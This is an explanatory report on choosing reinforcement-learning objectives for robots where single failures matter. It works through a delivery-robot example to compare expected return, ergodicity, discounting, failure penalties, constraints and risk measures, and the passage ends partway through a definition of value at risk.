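# Choosing learning objectives for robots where single failures matter more than average performance

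## What does a learning robot maximise, and when does the average mislead?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a machine learns to make a series of decisions by trial and error. It acts, receives a numerical score for what follows, and shifts its behaviour towards whatever earned higher scores. Engineers use this method to teach robots to walk, grasp, drive and fly, mostly where the behaviour would be too hard to program by hand. They still have to choose the objective, which is the quantity that training is meant to maximise, together with any conditions they put on it.

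Learning robots are usually trained to maximise an average. *Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2024), a book-length overview of the field, defines the goal as choosing the behaviour with the highest expected sum of rewards. That suits a robot that sorts parcels, where a missed grasp wastes a few seconds and the next thousand grasps make up for it. It less clearly suits a robot on a crowded pavement, where one bad trial can injure someone or wreck the machine. Researchers have proposed several changes to this basic set-up, from heavy penalties for failure to hard limits on what the robot may do at each step.

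### The parts of the problem

*Ergodicity in reinforcement learning* (Baumann, Noorani and colleagues, 2026) describes a delivery robot whose rewards can be worked out by hand. The robot earns 100 points for each delivery and loses 1 point for each time step, though a trip never scores below zero. It can take a direct 10-step route through a crowd, with a 1% chance per trip that someone destroys it, or a safe 20-step route around the crowd.

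The *state* is the robot's situation at a given moment, in as much detail as the robot needs to make its next decision. *Mathematical Foundations of Deep Learning* (2026) lists location, speed and direction as typical components, and the delivery robot's state would also include whether it is intact. An *action* is something the robot can do in a state, such as braking or turning; here the only action that matters is the choice of route. The *policy* is the robot's rule for choosing actions. It assigns a probability to every action in every state, so "take the crowded route three mornings in ten" is also a policy. The *reward* is the number the robot receives after each action, here −1 per step and +100 on delivery.

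An *episode* is one run of the task from its start to its end, and the *return* is the sum of the rewards in it. Since luck enters into most episodes, the same policy can produce many different returns. The *expected return* averages them over all the ways the episode could go, each weighted by its probability:

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[R] = \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T} r_t\right]$$

Here $\pi$ is the policy, $r_t$ the reward at step $t$, and $T$ the last step. The designer chooses $T$. An episode could be a single trip, a day's shift or the robot's whole working life, and the choice matters a good deal.

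Some tasks have no natural last step, so the sum of rewards can grow without limit. The usual solution is a *discount factor* $\gamma$ between 0 and 1, which multiplies a reward $k$ steps away by $\gamma^k$. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) explains that a constant reward $R$ at every step then adds up to a finite amount, $R/(1-\gamma)$, while a robot with a factor of zero maximises only its next reward. *Reinforcement Learning with Random Time Horizons* (2025) restates an old result that a discounted endless problem is equivalent to an undiscounted one that stops at a random time, so a factor of 0.99 amounts to a 1% chance at every step that the run ends. The drawback of discounting is what *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) calls "discounting bias", which systematically favours rewards that arrive soon.

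### One trip and many trips

On a single trip, the direct route has the higher average return. A successful delivery earns 100 − 10 = 90 points and a fatal trip earns none, so the expected return is 0.99 × 90 = 89.1. The safe route earns 100 − 20 = 80 every time. A robot that learns to maximise the expected return of one trip will therefore take the direct route through the crowd.

Now let it go through the crowd every day. It reaches its $n$th trip only if it has survived the $n-1$ before, which has probability $0.99^{n-1}$, so the expected total after $n$ trips is

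$$89.1 \times (1 + 0.99 + 0.99^2 + \dots + 0.99^{n-1}) = 8{,}910 \times (1 - 0.99^n).$$

The direct route's expected total never exceeds 8,910 points, however large $n$ becomes, because the robot completes an average of 99 deliveries, at 90 points each, before the fatal one. The safe route's total is $80n$ points, which grows without limit.

| Trips | Chance that a direct-route robot still exists | Expected total, direct route | Total, safe route |
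|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | 89 | 80 |
| 10 | 90% | 852 | 800 |
| 23 | 79% | 1,839 | 1,840 |
| 100 | 37% | 5,649 | 8,000 |
| 500 | 0.7% | 8,851 | 40,000 |

The safe route overtakes at the 23rd trip, by a single point, and after that the gap only widens.

Comparing the routes trip by trip slightly favours the safe one, because a direct trip takes half as long. If both robots start a new trip as soon as they finish the last, the robot in the crowd makes two trips for every one the other makes, and the lines cross much later, after about 1,900 time steps (190 direct trips against 95 safe ones). The ceiling of 8,910 does not change. The direct route therefore stays ahead for longer, but a robot meant to work for years should still avoid the crowd.

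### Averages over robots and averages over time

Baumann and colleagues trace the problem to rewards that are not *ergodic*. One can average rewards at a single moment across a very large fleet of robots running the same policy, or over time for one robot that runs forever. A reward process is ergodic if the two averages agree for every choice of moment and, with probability one, for every robot. A policy that is good for the fleet is then good for each robot in it. On the direct route, the fleet averages 89.1 points on the first trip, but every robot eventually fails for good and earns nothing afterwards, so its long-run average is zero. In Russian roulette, the classic example of a non-ergodic process, about one player in six dies if everyone in a group plays one round, but anyone who keeps playing eventually dies.

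The example that carries most of the argument in this literature is a coin toss, though, in which nobody is ever destroyed. An agent starts with 100 points and stakes a fraction $\alpha$ of its wealth on each toss of a fair coin. Heads adds 50% of the stake and tails takes away 40%. Since the average toss gains 5% of the stake, the expected wealth after $T$ rounds is

$$\mathbb{E}[R_T] = 100 \times (1 + 0.05\,\alpha)^T,$$

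and the way to make that as large as possible is to stake everything, every time.

Two rounds are enough to show the problem with this. With the full stake, the four equally likely results are 225, 90, 90 and 36. Their average is 110.25, which matches the formula, yet three of the four are losses. One head and one tail multiply wealth by 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9, so a player with ordinary luck loses about 5% a round. Over 1,000 rounds, the expected wealth climbs past $10^{23}$ points while the typical player's wealth falls to almost nothing. The expected value is correct, but it comes almost entirely from a tiny share of extremely lucky players, and that share shrinks towards zero as the game goes on.

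A learning algorithm can fall into the same trap even though it never sees the formula and only samples the game. In *Reinforcement learning with non-ergodic reward increments*, Baumann, Noorani and colleagues (2023) used proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a widely used algorithm, at its default settings to train an agent to maximise expected wealth. After 100,000 training episodes, the agent played 100 games of 1,000 rounds, starting each with 100 points. The median game ended with 0.00025 points, so the agent typically lost almost everything. The mean over the same games was 115 because of a few big wins, and it rose to about 48,010 when they ran the same policy a million times. In a game this lopsided, the sample mean depends on whether a rare jackpot turns up, so the median is the more reliable figure.

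### Two proposed remedies

One remedy keeps the algorithm and changes the reward. In the coin toss, the reward becomes the change in the logarithm of wealth. A win with the full stake then counts as log 1.5 ≈ 0.41 and a loss as log 0.6 ≈ −0.51, so betting everything has a negative average reward and training discourages it. The best stake on this scale, given by the Kelly criterion, is a quarter of one's wealth, which makes typical wealth grow by about 0.6% a round. With the logarithmic reward, PPO's median after 1,000 rounds was 5,645 points. A steady stake of one quarter would typically give around 50,000, so the agent had learned to increase its wealth but had not found the best policy.

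The logarithm works because wealth in this game multiplies, but in most tasks nobody knows beforehand how the rewards behave, so Baumann and colleagues estimate the transformation from data. They record a run, fit a curve for how the size of the swings depends on the return so far, and rescale the return so that the swings are about the same size everywhere. On the coin toss this did even better than the logarithm, with a median of 17,517. They also tried it on two standard simulated tasks, changing the machine between training and testing. On cart-pole, where a cart balances a pole, they doubled the pole's length and saw a slight gain. On reacher, where a two-link arm has to reach a target, they lengthened one link by half, and only the agent with the transformed reward still succeeded. Both results on these tasks are averages of five runs, and they show robustness to a change of body rather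 than an ability to survive a long life.

The second remedy puts the long run directly into the objective. Sheng and Baumann (2025), in *Beyond expected value*, maximise a weighted sum,

$$(1-\lambda)\,\mathbb{E}[\text{discounted return}] + \lambda\,G,$$

where $G$ is the growth rate of a single run over time and $\lambda$ sets how much it counts. For wealth that multiplies, the geometric mean of the growth factors gives $G$: multiply the factors of $N$ rounds and take the $N$th root. For 1.5 and 0.6 that is the square root of 0.9, or about 0.95, which is the loss a typical player suffers. Rewards in other tasks may be negative, and roots of negative numbers cause trouble, so the algorithm in fact takes the $N$th root of the size of the summed rewards over a short window and restores the sign. On cart-pole and on a simulated lunar lander, most of the values of $\lambda$ they tried raised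 the median return.

It is hard to say how much of that improvement comes from addressing non-ergodicity. Sheng and Baumann describe the rewards of cart-pole as relatively ergodic, but the 2023 paper, which Baumann co-wrote, treats the same task as non-ergodic because an episode ends for good when the pole drops. Baumann and colleagues concede in their 2026 article that nobody yet has a principled measure of how non-ergodic a task is. They also concede that researchers have tried these methods only in fairly simple environments, and none of the evidence here comes from real robots.

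### How much of the fault lies in the horizon?

The delivery robot's problem can be solved without a new theory, by treating its whole working life as one episode that ends if the robot is destroyed. The plain expected return is then the quantity in the table above, and it favours the safe route for any reasonably long life. The original objective misled the robot because it stopped at the end of one trip and so gave no value to the trips that destruction would cancel. Baumann and colleagues partly make this point when they describe the mistake as a focus on short-term averages.

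A trip through the crowd earns 9.1 points more on average than the safe route, but carries a 1% risk of losing everything the robot would have earned later. The trip is worthwhile only if those future earnings are worth less than 910 points, since 1% of 910 is 9.1. For a robot with hundreds of deliveries ahead of it, they are worth far more than that.

Besides the strict definition of ergodicity, Baumann and colleagues offer a weaker one, *asymptotic* ergodicity, which compares the fleet average with the average of a single life only in the long run. The direct route satisfies the weaker definition because after a few thousand trips nearly every robot in the fleet is scrap, so the fleet average has fallen to zero and matches the average of a single life. The two averages differ early on, and an objective that covers a robot's whole life includes those early trips as well as the later ones.

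Engineers can easily lose the long horizon by accident when they cut training into short runs for convenience. *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (2017) explains why the algorithm must then handle a run differently depending on why it ended. If a run stops because time ran out, the algorithm should add its own estimate of the reward the robot would have gone on to collect. If the run stops because the robot broke, the algorithm should add nothing. If a programmer adds nothing in either case, the robot learns as if it could collect no reward after the current parcel, and the comparison is again 89.1 against 80.

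The discount factor can cause the same problem. With a common choice of 0.99 per step, and a fatal trip again counted as zero, the discounted value of always taking the direct route is about 774 points, and that of always taking the safe route is about 354. The robot therefore walks into the crowd, even though its episodes formally never end, because rewards a few hundred steps away add almost nothing to the total. It prefers the safe route only when the discount factor reaches about 0.9992, which corresponds to looking some 1,250 steps ahead. Baumann and colleagues say that how discounting and ergodicity fit together in reinforcement learning is still an open question, but for this robot the effect of discounting can be calculated directly.

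The reply does not apply to some cases, including the coin toss. Lengthening the horizon there makes matters worse, because staking everything maximises expected wealth for every $T$, and the gap between expected wealth and the typical player's wealth widens with each round. Some methods instead maximise average reward per step over an endless run. With this objective, the delivery robot would take the safe route, which earns 4 points a step against zero in the long run. But the objective takes the expected value before extending the horizon to infinity, so staking everything is still optimal in the coin toss. The fault in this case lies with the average. Robots may not face such games often, because their rewards mostly add up across deliveries rather than multiplying what they have already earned. The coin toss is therefore a sound objection to expected return in general, but a weaker one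 to its use in a warehouse.

The other gap is that expected return over a lifetime values the robot at its future earnings and gives everything else a value of zero. The 910-point rule therefore recommends going through the crowd on the robot's last eleven trips, when too little future return remains to be worth protecting. That maximises expected return, but nobody wants it if the collision that destroys the robot might also hurt a bystander. Someone has to add a penalty for such harm to the objective or set a limit on it.

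### Failures and misses

The reward in the delivery example gives zero both to a robot that gets lost and brings the parcel home and to a robot that ends up in pieces. This report calls an event a *failure* if it injures someone or does damage that cannot be undone cheaply. A *miss* is a trial that does not achieve the task but does no harm, such as dropping a parcel that the robot can pick up again. Averages handle misses well because misses are frequent and each has about the same effect. A policy that misses slightly more often but works much faster may be better, and *throughput*, the number of successful completions per unit of time, measures that trade-off fairly. It is less clear that later successes can make up for a failure, because they may never come or may benefit someone other than the person who was hurt.

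Whether an event is a miss or a failure depends more on the machine and its surroundings than on the type of event. *SACSoN* (2023) describes a mobile robot that learns to drive among people. When its bumper registers a collision, the robot backs away by about half a metre, turns by about 45 degrees and carries on. This frees it from 70% of simple collisions with obstacles that are hard to see, such as glass or objects lower than its camera. In other cases it wedges itself among obstacles or gets a wheel stuck on an air vent, and a person has to steer it out remotely. All of these are misses as long as nothing breaks, although the remote rescues take up somebody's time. The same bump at higher speed, or against a small child, would be a failure. Misses and failures also affect learning differently on real hardware. *A Learnable Safety Measure* (2019) points out that failures take time, damage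 the robot or its surroundings, and often teach the robot little.

### States from which there is no way back

A robot's failure can become unavoidable before it happens. LaValle (2020), in *The region of inevitable collision*, a section of a planning textbook, describes a robotic vehicle driving at 100 km/h towards a large wall 2 metres away. It hasn't hit the wall yet, but no braking or steering can prevent the collision. The distance a vehicle needs to stop is $v^2/2b$, where $v$ is its speed and $b$ its maximum deceleration, so doubling the speed quadruples the distance. Suppose the delivery robot can brake at 1 metre per second squared. It needs half a metre to stop from 1 m/s and 2 metres to stop from 2 m/s. At the same spot, 1.5 metres from a wall, it can therefore stop in time at the lower speed but not at the higher one.

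A state is *viable* if at least one way of controlling the robot from there never leads to failure. *Safe Value Functions* (Massiani, Heim and colleagues, 2021) calls the set of all viable states the *viability kernel*. In the paper's setting, where the same action in the same state always has the same result, a robot that leaves the kernel fails within finite time whatever it does. Forbidding only the failure itself is therefore too weak, and the robot has to be told to stay in viable states. A robot told only not to touch a wall can keep up its speed without touching it until no available action can prevent a collision.

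The robot also has fewer safe actions as it nears the edge of the kernel. Far from the wall, it can speed up, coast or brake. Closer to the wall, it has to brake hard, and at the edge of the kernel it has to brake as hard as it can. *A Learnable Safety Measure* scores a state's safety by measuring how many of the available actions would keep the robot viable.

Chance affects what happens in the crowd, so the delivery robot cannot bring its risk to zero once it takes the direct route. If viability required certain safety, the robot would stop being viable when it entered the crowd. *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a looser definition, under which a state is viable if some policy keeps the system safe with probability at least $1-\delta$ over a set number of steps. A robot in the middle of the crowd can finish its trip and take the safe route from then on, which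 keeps its total risk to at most 1%. It is therefore viable if the designer accepts a $\delta$ of 5%, but may not be if the designer requires 0.1%.

The boundary is easy to calculate for the wall, where there is one obstacle and one formula. For realistic machines, LaValle reports that planning software does not compute the region of inevitable collision, because it is too complicated, and that the difficulty grows with momentum and clutter. A heavy delivery robot on a busy pavement has a lot of momentum and many obstacles around it, so its region would be hard to compute.

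## Can a large penalty for failure do the job?

The simplest way to change a robot's objective is to subtract a fixed *penalty* from its reward whenever it fails. The designer can keep the learning algorithm and nearly all of the training code, because the penalty is just another term in the sum of rewards. The designer must still choose the size of the penalty, and there may be no size that works.

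### Putting a price on failure

The best argument for penalties comes from expected-utility theory, the standard account of rational choice under risk. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in the 1940s that anyone whose preferences between gambles meet a few consistency conditions behaves as if they gave each outcome a number, its *utility*, and chose the gamble with the highest average utility. A robot can therefore maximize an average, as long as the numbers being averaged are the right ones. If the designer has set the penalty for failure correctly, it already includes everything that makes failure bad, and a further objective could only push the robot away from what the designer prefers.

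The theory allows for caution. Skalse and Abate (2024) point out in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* that most people would rather have $900,000 for certain than an even chance of $2,000,000, although the gamble is worth $1,000,000 on average. A second million adds less to most lives than the first, and a utility function can represent this by flattening out as money increases. The logarithm of wealth, which protected the typical player in the coin toss, is one such function.

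For the delivery robot the calculation takes one line. If destruction costs $P$ points, a trip through the crowd is worth

$$0.99 \times 90 - 0.01\,P = 89.1 - 0.01\,P$$

on average, which falls below the safe route's 80 points once $P$ exceeds 910. Before, the same 910 points stood for the future earnings that destruction would cancel. A penalty can therefore replace a long horizon, and in one respect it works better, because the robot now also stays out of the crowd on its last eleven trips.

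By the same calculation, an operator with cheap robots should accept the risk. Suppose each lost robot subtracts 500 points and is replaced at once. Over 1,000 trips through the crowd, the operator expects to lose ten robots, or 5,000 points, and still finish 4,100 points ahead of the safe route. If only robots are harmed, that choice seems reasonable.

The difficulty is setting the right penalty. If one in twenty collisions that destroy the robot also injures a bystander, the safe route scores higher once the penalty for an injury exceeds 8,200 points, and someone has to decide whether an injury warrants that much. The right penalty also depends on how long trips take. Because direct trips are twice as quick, an operator who replaces robots immediately and counts points per hour should send them through the crowd until the penalty for destruction reaches 4,910 points, more than five times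 the original figure.

### A finite penalty can be enough

Designers often adjust the penalty for failure until the robot behaves as they want. Massiani and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, penalizing failure by $p$ points has the same solutions as forbidding it, for every $p$ above some finite threshold. When the robot starts from a viable state, the best policy under such a penalty never fails, and it collects as much reward as any policy that never fails could. Raising the penalty further does no harm, because a robot that never fails never incurs it.

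The proof works by comparing the values of states, where the *value* of a state is the highest return available from it. A robot that leaves the viable states must fail within some number of steps, $T_f$. Until then it can collect at most the highest reward on offer at each step, and then it pays the penalty. A larger penalty therefore lowers the value of every state from which failure is unavoidable. The value of a viable state has a floor, though, because a safe policy is available there and never pays. With a large enough penalty, leaving the viable states is always worse than staying. In discrete time, the threshold is

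$$p^* = \left[R_U\,\frac{1-\gamma^{T_f+1}}{1-\gamma} + \frac{R_{\text{out}} - R_{\text{in}}}{\gamma} - V_{\min}\right]\frac{1}{\gamma^{T_f}}.$$

Here $R_U$ is the highest reward in any doomed state, $R_{\text{out}}$ the highest reward for a step that does not lead to a viable state, $R_{\text{in}}$ the lowest reward for a step that does, and $V_{\min}$ the lowest value of any viable state under the best safe policy. The formula gives a sufficient penalty, but in some problems a smaller one is enough.

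*Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future* (2022) derives a parallel result for a slightly different scheme, in which an agent that enters an unsafe state stays there and loses $C$ points at every step for ever. If an unsafe action leads to such a state within $H$ steps, it offers at best $H$ steps of the maximum reward $r_{\max}$ followed by endless losses. A safe action guarantees at least the minimum reward $r_{\min}$ for ever. The safe action is therefore better whenever

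$$C > \frac{r_{\max}-r_{\min}}{\gamma^{H}} - r_{\max}.$$

Both formulas divide by the discount factor raised to the time until failure, so the penalty needed grows exponentially with that time. Massiani and colleagues illustrate this with a robot on a shelf. It loses one point per unit of time until it reaches the far end, five units away, and they deliberately reward it with one point per unit of time while it falls off the near end. With a discounting time-scale of one unit, the penalty needed to keep the robot on the shelf is about 4.4 points if the fall lasts one unit, 295 if it lasts five, and about 43,900 if it lasts ten.

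### Distant failures and misplaced rewards

With a discount factor of 0.99 per step, a failure 500 steps away counts for only 0.7% of its penalty. The relevant delay is the time between the robot's last chance to avoid the failure and the failure itself. A collision in the crowd comes at most 10 steps after the choice of route, so it keeps at least 90% of its weight. But suppose the robot takes a kerb too fast and cracks a wheel bearing, which gives out 500 steps later and wrecks the machine. At the kerb, a penalty of 910 points counts for only about 6, and the designer would have to raise it to roughly 138,500 for it to count for 910 there.

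When a chain of events leads to an unavoidable failure, Massiani and colleagues recommend penalising the earliest event. With a sensor that detects the crack, the designer can penalise the robot at the kerb and avoid most of the discounting. A discount factor closer to 1 also helps in many cases, but it can backfire when the robot loses points at every step for behaving safely. The robot then gives those future losses more weight and may crash early to avoid them.

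A penalty also has to outweigh any reward the robot can collect before it fails. Massiani and colleagues simulate a satellite with a thruster that pushes it towards or away from the planet. The satellite fails if it crashes or drifts out of radio range. When they reward it only for reaching a stable orbit at the right height, any penalty above zero is enough. But designers usually add intermediate rewards to speed up learning, so they also try giving one point per step for being near the right height at any speed. The satellite can then collect points as it speeds through that height towards a crash, and the penalty has to reach 111 before the value function is safe everywhere. In another version, they subtract reward for high speed and thruster use. Some viable states then get lower values than doomed ones, and the required penalty is 136.

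Rewarding a robot for being in viable states, or penalizing it for being in doomed ones, never raises the threshold. The designer can do this without knowing the threshold, provided they know roughly where the viable states are.

The theorem does not directly cover the delivery robot, because it assumes that nothing happens by chance. It also requires a viable starting state and an upper limit on how long a doomed robot can delay its failure. Massiani and colleagues also assume exact values, but most learning robots estimate values with a neural network, where changing the estimate for one state can change the estimates for others. A penalty for failing may therefore distort the values of safe states. Whether some finite penalty still guarantees safety in that case is an open question.

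In practice, penalties often work reasonably well without the guarantee. Massiani and colleagues cite a benchmark on Safety Gym, a set of simulated tasks for testing safe learning. In that benchmark, penalty methods found policies that stayed within the safety limits and did better than constrained policy optimisation, an algorithm designed for such limits.

### Learning the penalty from experience

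In *ROSARL*, Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues (2024) study environments where outcomes are partly random. Failure may be impossible to rule out in these environments, so they call a policy safe if it minimizes the probability of failure. The *Minmax penalty* is the smallest penalty for failure that makes every optimal policy safe in this sense, whatever the rewards for the task.

Its size depends on two properties of the environment. The *diameter* $D$ measures how long an episode can last on average, and so how much task reward there is to gain or lose. The *controllability* $C$ is the smallest difference that a change of policy can make to the probability of failure. If each reward lies between $R_{\min}$ and $R_{\max}$, a riskier policy can gain at most $(R_{\max}-R_{\min})D$ points over a safer one. It also fails more often by at least $C$, so a penalty of

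$$(R_{\max}-R_{\min})\,\frac{D}{C}$$

always wipes out the gain.

The delivery robot's rewards lie between −1 and 100, its trips last at most 20 steps, and the two routes differ in risk by 1%. The formula gives 101 × 20 / 0.01 = 202,000 points, while the true threshold is 910. The bound is loose because it must hold for every reward function in the range, including some that give far more reward for going through the crowd. If the routes differed in risk by only 0.1%, the bound would be ten times larger.

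Nangue Tasse and colleagues vary the penalty on a chain-walk, a toy problem with few states, and record how often the optimal policy fails and how long it takes to learn. Small penalties can leave the optimal policy unsafe, and large ones can slow learning. They also let an agent estimate the penalty as it learns to cross a grid that contains lava. The agent learns a short path or a long one, depending on how much random noise affects its moves. On Safety Gym, they report that the agent learns safer policies than existing methods do and still completes the task when it can do so safely. All these results come from simulations.

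They also prove that estimating the Minmax penalty accurately is NP-hard, so no known method can do it efficiently in large problems. Their practical algorithm therefore approximates the bound using the agent's own value estimates. *An Unreasonably Simple Approach to Safe RL* (Nangue Tasse, Nemecek and colleagues, 2026), a later paper by largely the same group, uses a very short rule in which the agent tracks its highest and lowest estimates of the value of any state and sets the penalty to the difference between them.

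This rule adds no new settings to tune and works with any standard learning algorithm, but it may be too weak for rare failures. If the delivery robot's estimates ran from 0 to 100 points, its penalty would be 100, and a trip through the crowd would still be worth 88.1 points, compared with 80 for the other route. The estimates would have to spread much further before the robot changed its route. That could happen if its sensors detected the moments just before a collision, because those states would get very low values, which would raise the penalty. There are no such states if the danger is a small, constant chance spread over the whole crowd.

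Setting an enormous penalty to be safe makes learning harder. Massiani and colleagues warn of poor exploration and numerical problems. With a penalty of 202,000 points, an estimation error of just 0.1% of the penalty is 202 points, more than the robot can earn on a whole trip. An error that large hides the difference between a good safe route and a mediocre one. A penalty of any size also cannot affect trial-and-error learning until a failure has happened, and a robot that goes through the crowd 69 times has an even chance of never failing.

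### When every route carries some risk

So far the safe route has been perfectly safe. Suppose instead that the robot has a 0.1% chance of destruction on it, and that the robot may also stay in the depot and earn nothing. A trip around the crowd is then worth 79.92 − 0.001$P$ points. The best policy depends on the penalty:

| Penalty for destruction | Best policy | Chance of destruction per trip |
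|---|---|---|
| Below 1,020 | Through the crowd | 1% |
| 1,020 to 79,920 | Around the crowd | 0.1% |
| Above 79,920 | Stay in the depot | 0% |

If every delivery carries some risk of failure, a large enough penalty keeps the robot in the depot permanently. A smaller penalty sets how much output the designer will accept in return for a failure. At 50,000 points, the designer accepts one destroyed robot for every 50,000 points of deliveries. That may be a reasonable trade for a robot, but if the failure is an injury to a pedestrian, the designer is trading injuries for deliveries, even if unintentionally. Massiani and colleagues themselves expect penalties to work less well when uncertainty makes it impossible to guarantee that the robot avoids failure, and they suggest limiting the probability of failure in those cases.

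A penalty is a poor way to enforce such a limit. If the designer allows a 0.5% chance of destruction per trip in the example with the perfectly safe route, the robot does best by taking the direct route on half of its trips, chosen at random, for an average of 84.55 points. With a penalty below 910, it always takes the direct route, and with a penalty above 910, it never does. At exactly 910, every mixture of the two routes scores the same.

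Massiani and colleagues construct a similar case in which an agent can stay safe or take a rewarding action that leads to failure. Under the limit they set, the best policy takes the risky action one time in ten, and only a penalty of 10 points makes that policy optimal. But with that penalty, never taking the action and always taking it are also optimal, so a learning algorithm could settle on either.

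### What a single reward cannot express

Skalse and Abate show that the problem with limits is general. They study rewards that are *scalar*, meaning a single number, and *Markov*, meaning that the number depends only on the current state and action. Suppose a designer has several such rewards, say one for deliveries and one for safety, and a rule that ranks policies by their scores on each. They prove that a single reward can reproduce the ranking only if the rule amounts to a weighted sum of the scores. No single reward can therefore reproduce a rule that maximizes deliveries among sufficiently safe policies, except in trivial cases, such as when every policy meets the safety limit.

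Under a limit of 0.5%, the delivery robot does better taking the direct route on 40% of trips than on 20%, because it earns more and still meets the limit, and better than on 60%, which breaks the limit. No penalty can reproduce this ranking. Whatever the penalty, the expected return changes in a straight line as the robot takes the direct route more often, so it cannot be higher at 40% than at both 20% and 60%.

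These results are about how a reward ranks all policies, not just which one it ranks best. Skalse and Abate acknowledge that for any deterministic policy that does not change over time, some reward makes it the best one. They care about the whole ranking because robots rarely find the best policy, and the objective should then prefer the less dangerous of two imperfect ones.

Their other main result concerns aversion to risk over the whole return. Someone who prefers a certain 5 points to an even chance of 11 might want to build this preference into a new reward. Skalse and Abate show that no Markov reward can do this in general once the discount factor is at least 0.5, as it nearly always is in practice. A new reward that keeps the possible runs in the same order can only stretch or shift the return. Whether a gamble is worth taking may also depend on how much the robot has already earned,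 and a Markov reward cannot depend on earnings unless the state records them. A logarithmic reward could work in the coin toss because the state there includes wealth. Skalse and Abate acknowledge such exceptions, but object that the designer must know a lot about the environment to build the reward, and that it may fail in another environment.

The two results have different implications for expected-utility theory. An aversion to gambling with the total return is consistent with the theory, so the theory may be right here even though the usual form of reward cannot express that aversion. A hard limit on risk is less consistent with it. Under a limit of 0.5%, a risk of 0.51% is unacceptable however high the return, while reducing the risk from 0.49% to 0.1% has no value. A defender of the theory can say that this preference is odd and that little is lost if a reward function cannot express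 it.

Skalse and Abate also discuss instructions about what a robot *could* do, such as "always be able to return to the start". A requirement to stay in viable states is another example. A reward can express such an instruction in any one environment, but in general no single reward expresses it in every environment. A penalty tuned to keep the robot in viable states on one pavement may therefore fail to do so on another.

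Subramani, Williams and colleagues (2023) compared 17 ways of writing down objectives in *On the Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning*. One is linear temporal logic, in which the designer writes a statement about the whole run, such as "never collide and eventually deliver", and the robot maximises the probability that the statement comes true. Another is the reward machine, which has a small memory and switches between reward functions as events occur. Each of these two can express some task that the other cannot. The most expressive options can express every task that those ranked below them can, but Subramani and colleagues suspect that nobody can optimise them in general. They conclude that no option can both express everything the others can and be optimised easily with current techniques.

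### Penalties or constraints?

The obvious alternative is to state the limit and train the robot to respect it. Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, argue that this should be the normal choice in deep learning whenever a requirement is non-negotiable, partly because of the all-or-nothing behaviour described above. They give a small mathematical problem in which every fixed penalty leads either to a solution that breaks the limit or to one that is stricter than necessary and performs much worse. The delivery robot's half-and-half policy at least ties for best at 910 points, but in their problem no penalty makes the right solution even tie for best.

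They also object to the amount of tuning a penalty needs. Its effect depends on the scale of the other rewards, so the designer has to train, look at the result, adjust the penalty and train again. In one of their examples, a neural network has to do without at least half of its parameters, and finding a suitable penalty takes seven full training runs. They prefer methods that adjust the penalty during a single run, raising it while the network breaks the limit and lowering it when the network is well within the limit.

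Ramirez and colleagues test a method that adapts the penalty on a classification task where the average predicted probability of one class must be at least 70%. They first tried 20 fixed penalties, spread over six orders of magnitude, and none came within a percentage point of the target. The adaptive method still requires choosing how fast the penalty changes, but it hit the target for 15 of the same 20 values. It reached 84% accuracy, against 74% for the fixed penalty that came closest to the target, and took about 5% longer per run. Ramirez and colleagues concede that a finer search might have found a suitable fixed penalty. None of their experiments involves a robot, where a rare failure would be much harder to measure than an average prediction.

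The remaining objection to a large penalty is about accountability. An engineer who lowers a penalty from 5,000 to 2,000 points seems to be doing routine tuning, even if the robot now injures more people. An engineer who raises the permitted risk from 0.1% to 0.3% has visibly relaxed a requirement, and other people can check whether the robot meets the new one. Accountability is probably the strongest reason to state a limit for a machine that works among strangers, and it holds even when the penalty and the limit lead to the same behaviour.

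Ramirez and colleagues take up five counterarguments. They accept that a penalty is the better choice when the designer wants less of something, such as the robot's dropped parcels, but has no clear threshold for it. They also accept that penalties are easy to use and often give adequate results, but deny that an adequate compromise satisfies a non-negotiable requirement. Constrained training can oscillate or diverge, which they regard as a reason to improve the methods. The last counterargument is that a model may stay within a limit with its training data but exceed it in use. They reply that penalties have the same weakness. That is true, but it means neither method gives any assurance that a robot trained in simulation will stay within its limits on a real street.

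A defender of expected utility can also object to limiting the failure rate. When the safe route is perfectly safe, tightening the limit from 0.5% to 0.4% lowers the delivery robot's average score by 0.91 points a trip and saves one robot per thousand trips, so the designer gives up 910 points for each robot saved. If a robot is worth more than that, the limit should be zero, and if it is worth less, there should be no limit. Only a designer who values a robot at exactly 910 points has no reason to change the limit. This criticism is fair when the designer chooses the limit and knows how much a failure matters. It is weaker when a regulator or an insurer sets the limit, or when the people involved cannot agree on how much an injury should count.

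## Which measure of risk should a robot use?

A designer who is unhappy with both penalties and limits can change how the robot's possible returns are summarised. A *risk measure* is a rule that turns a distribution of outcomes into one number, which the robot maximises in place of the expected return. The average and the worst case are both risk measures. *Risk-Aware Robotics* (Akella, Dixit and colleagues, 2024), a survey of the field, uses the example of a rescue robot in a collapsed building to explain why both may be unsuitable. A robot that plans for the worst case may find no acceptable path through the rubble, since every path carries some risk, while one that plans for the average may take a path that traps it and ends the mission.

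Most of this literature uses costs, where larger numbers are worse. The delivery robot earns points, so the formulas in the next part use returns, as in *R2L* (Farhi, 2025), and a higher score is better. Let $R$ be the return of one trip. On the direct route, $R$ is 90 with probability 0.99 and 0 otherwise. On the safe route, it is always 80. All the measures below give a guaranteed return of 80 a score of 80, so the robot takes the direct route through the crowd whenever that route scores above 80.

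### The measures applied to one trip

The *worst case* is the lowest return that can occur. It is 0 on the direct route, so the robot goes around. In *Risk-averse autonomous systems*, Wang and Chapman (2021) find this measure suitable when engineers can reliably bound the disturbances a machine may face and the resulting policy is not too cautious to use. They report that it has been very successful in aerospace. It is less suitable for pavements. If the safe route has even a 0.1% chance of destruction, its worst case is also 0, the same as staying in the depot, so the measure ranks all three options equally.

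A *variance penalty* starts from the average and subtracts a multiple of the variance, the average squared distance from the mean:

$$\mathbb{E}[R] - \lambda\,\mathrm{Var}(R).$$

The variance of the direct route is 0.99 × 0.01 × 90², or about 80.2, so its score is 89.1 − 80.2λ. The robot switches to the safe route once λ exceeds about 0.113.

*Value at risk* at level α is a quantile, the return that marks off the worst fraction α of outcomes:

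$$\mathrm{VaR}_\alpha(R) = \min\{x : P(R \le x) \ge \alpha\}.$$

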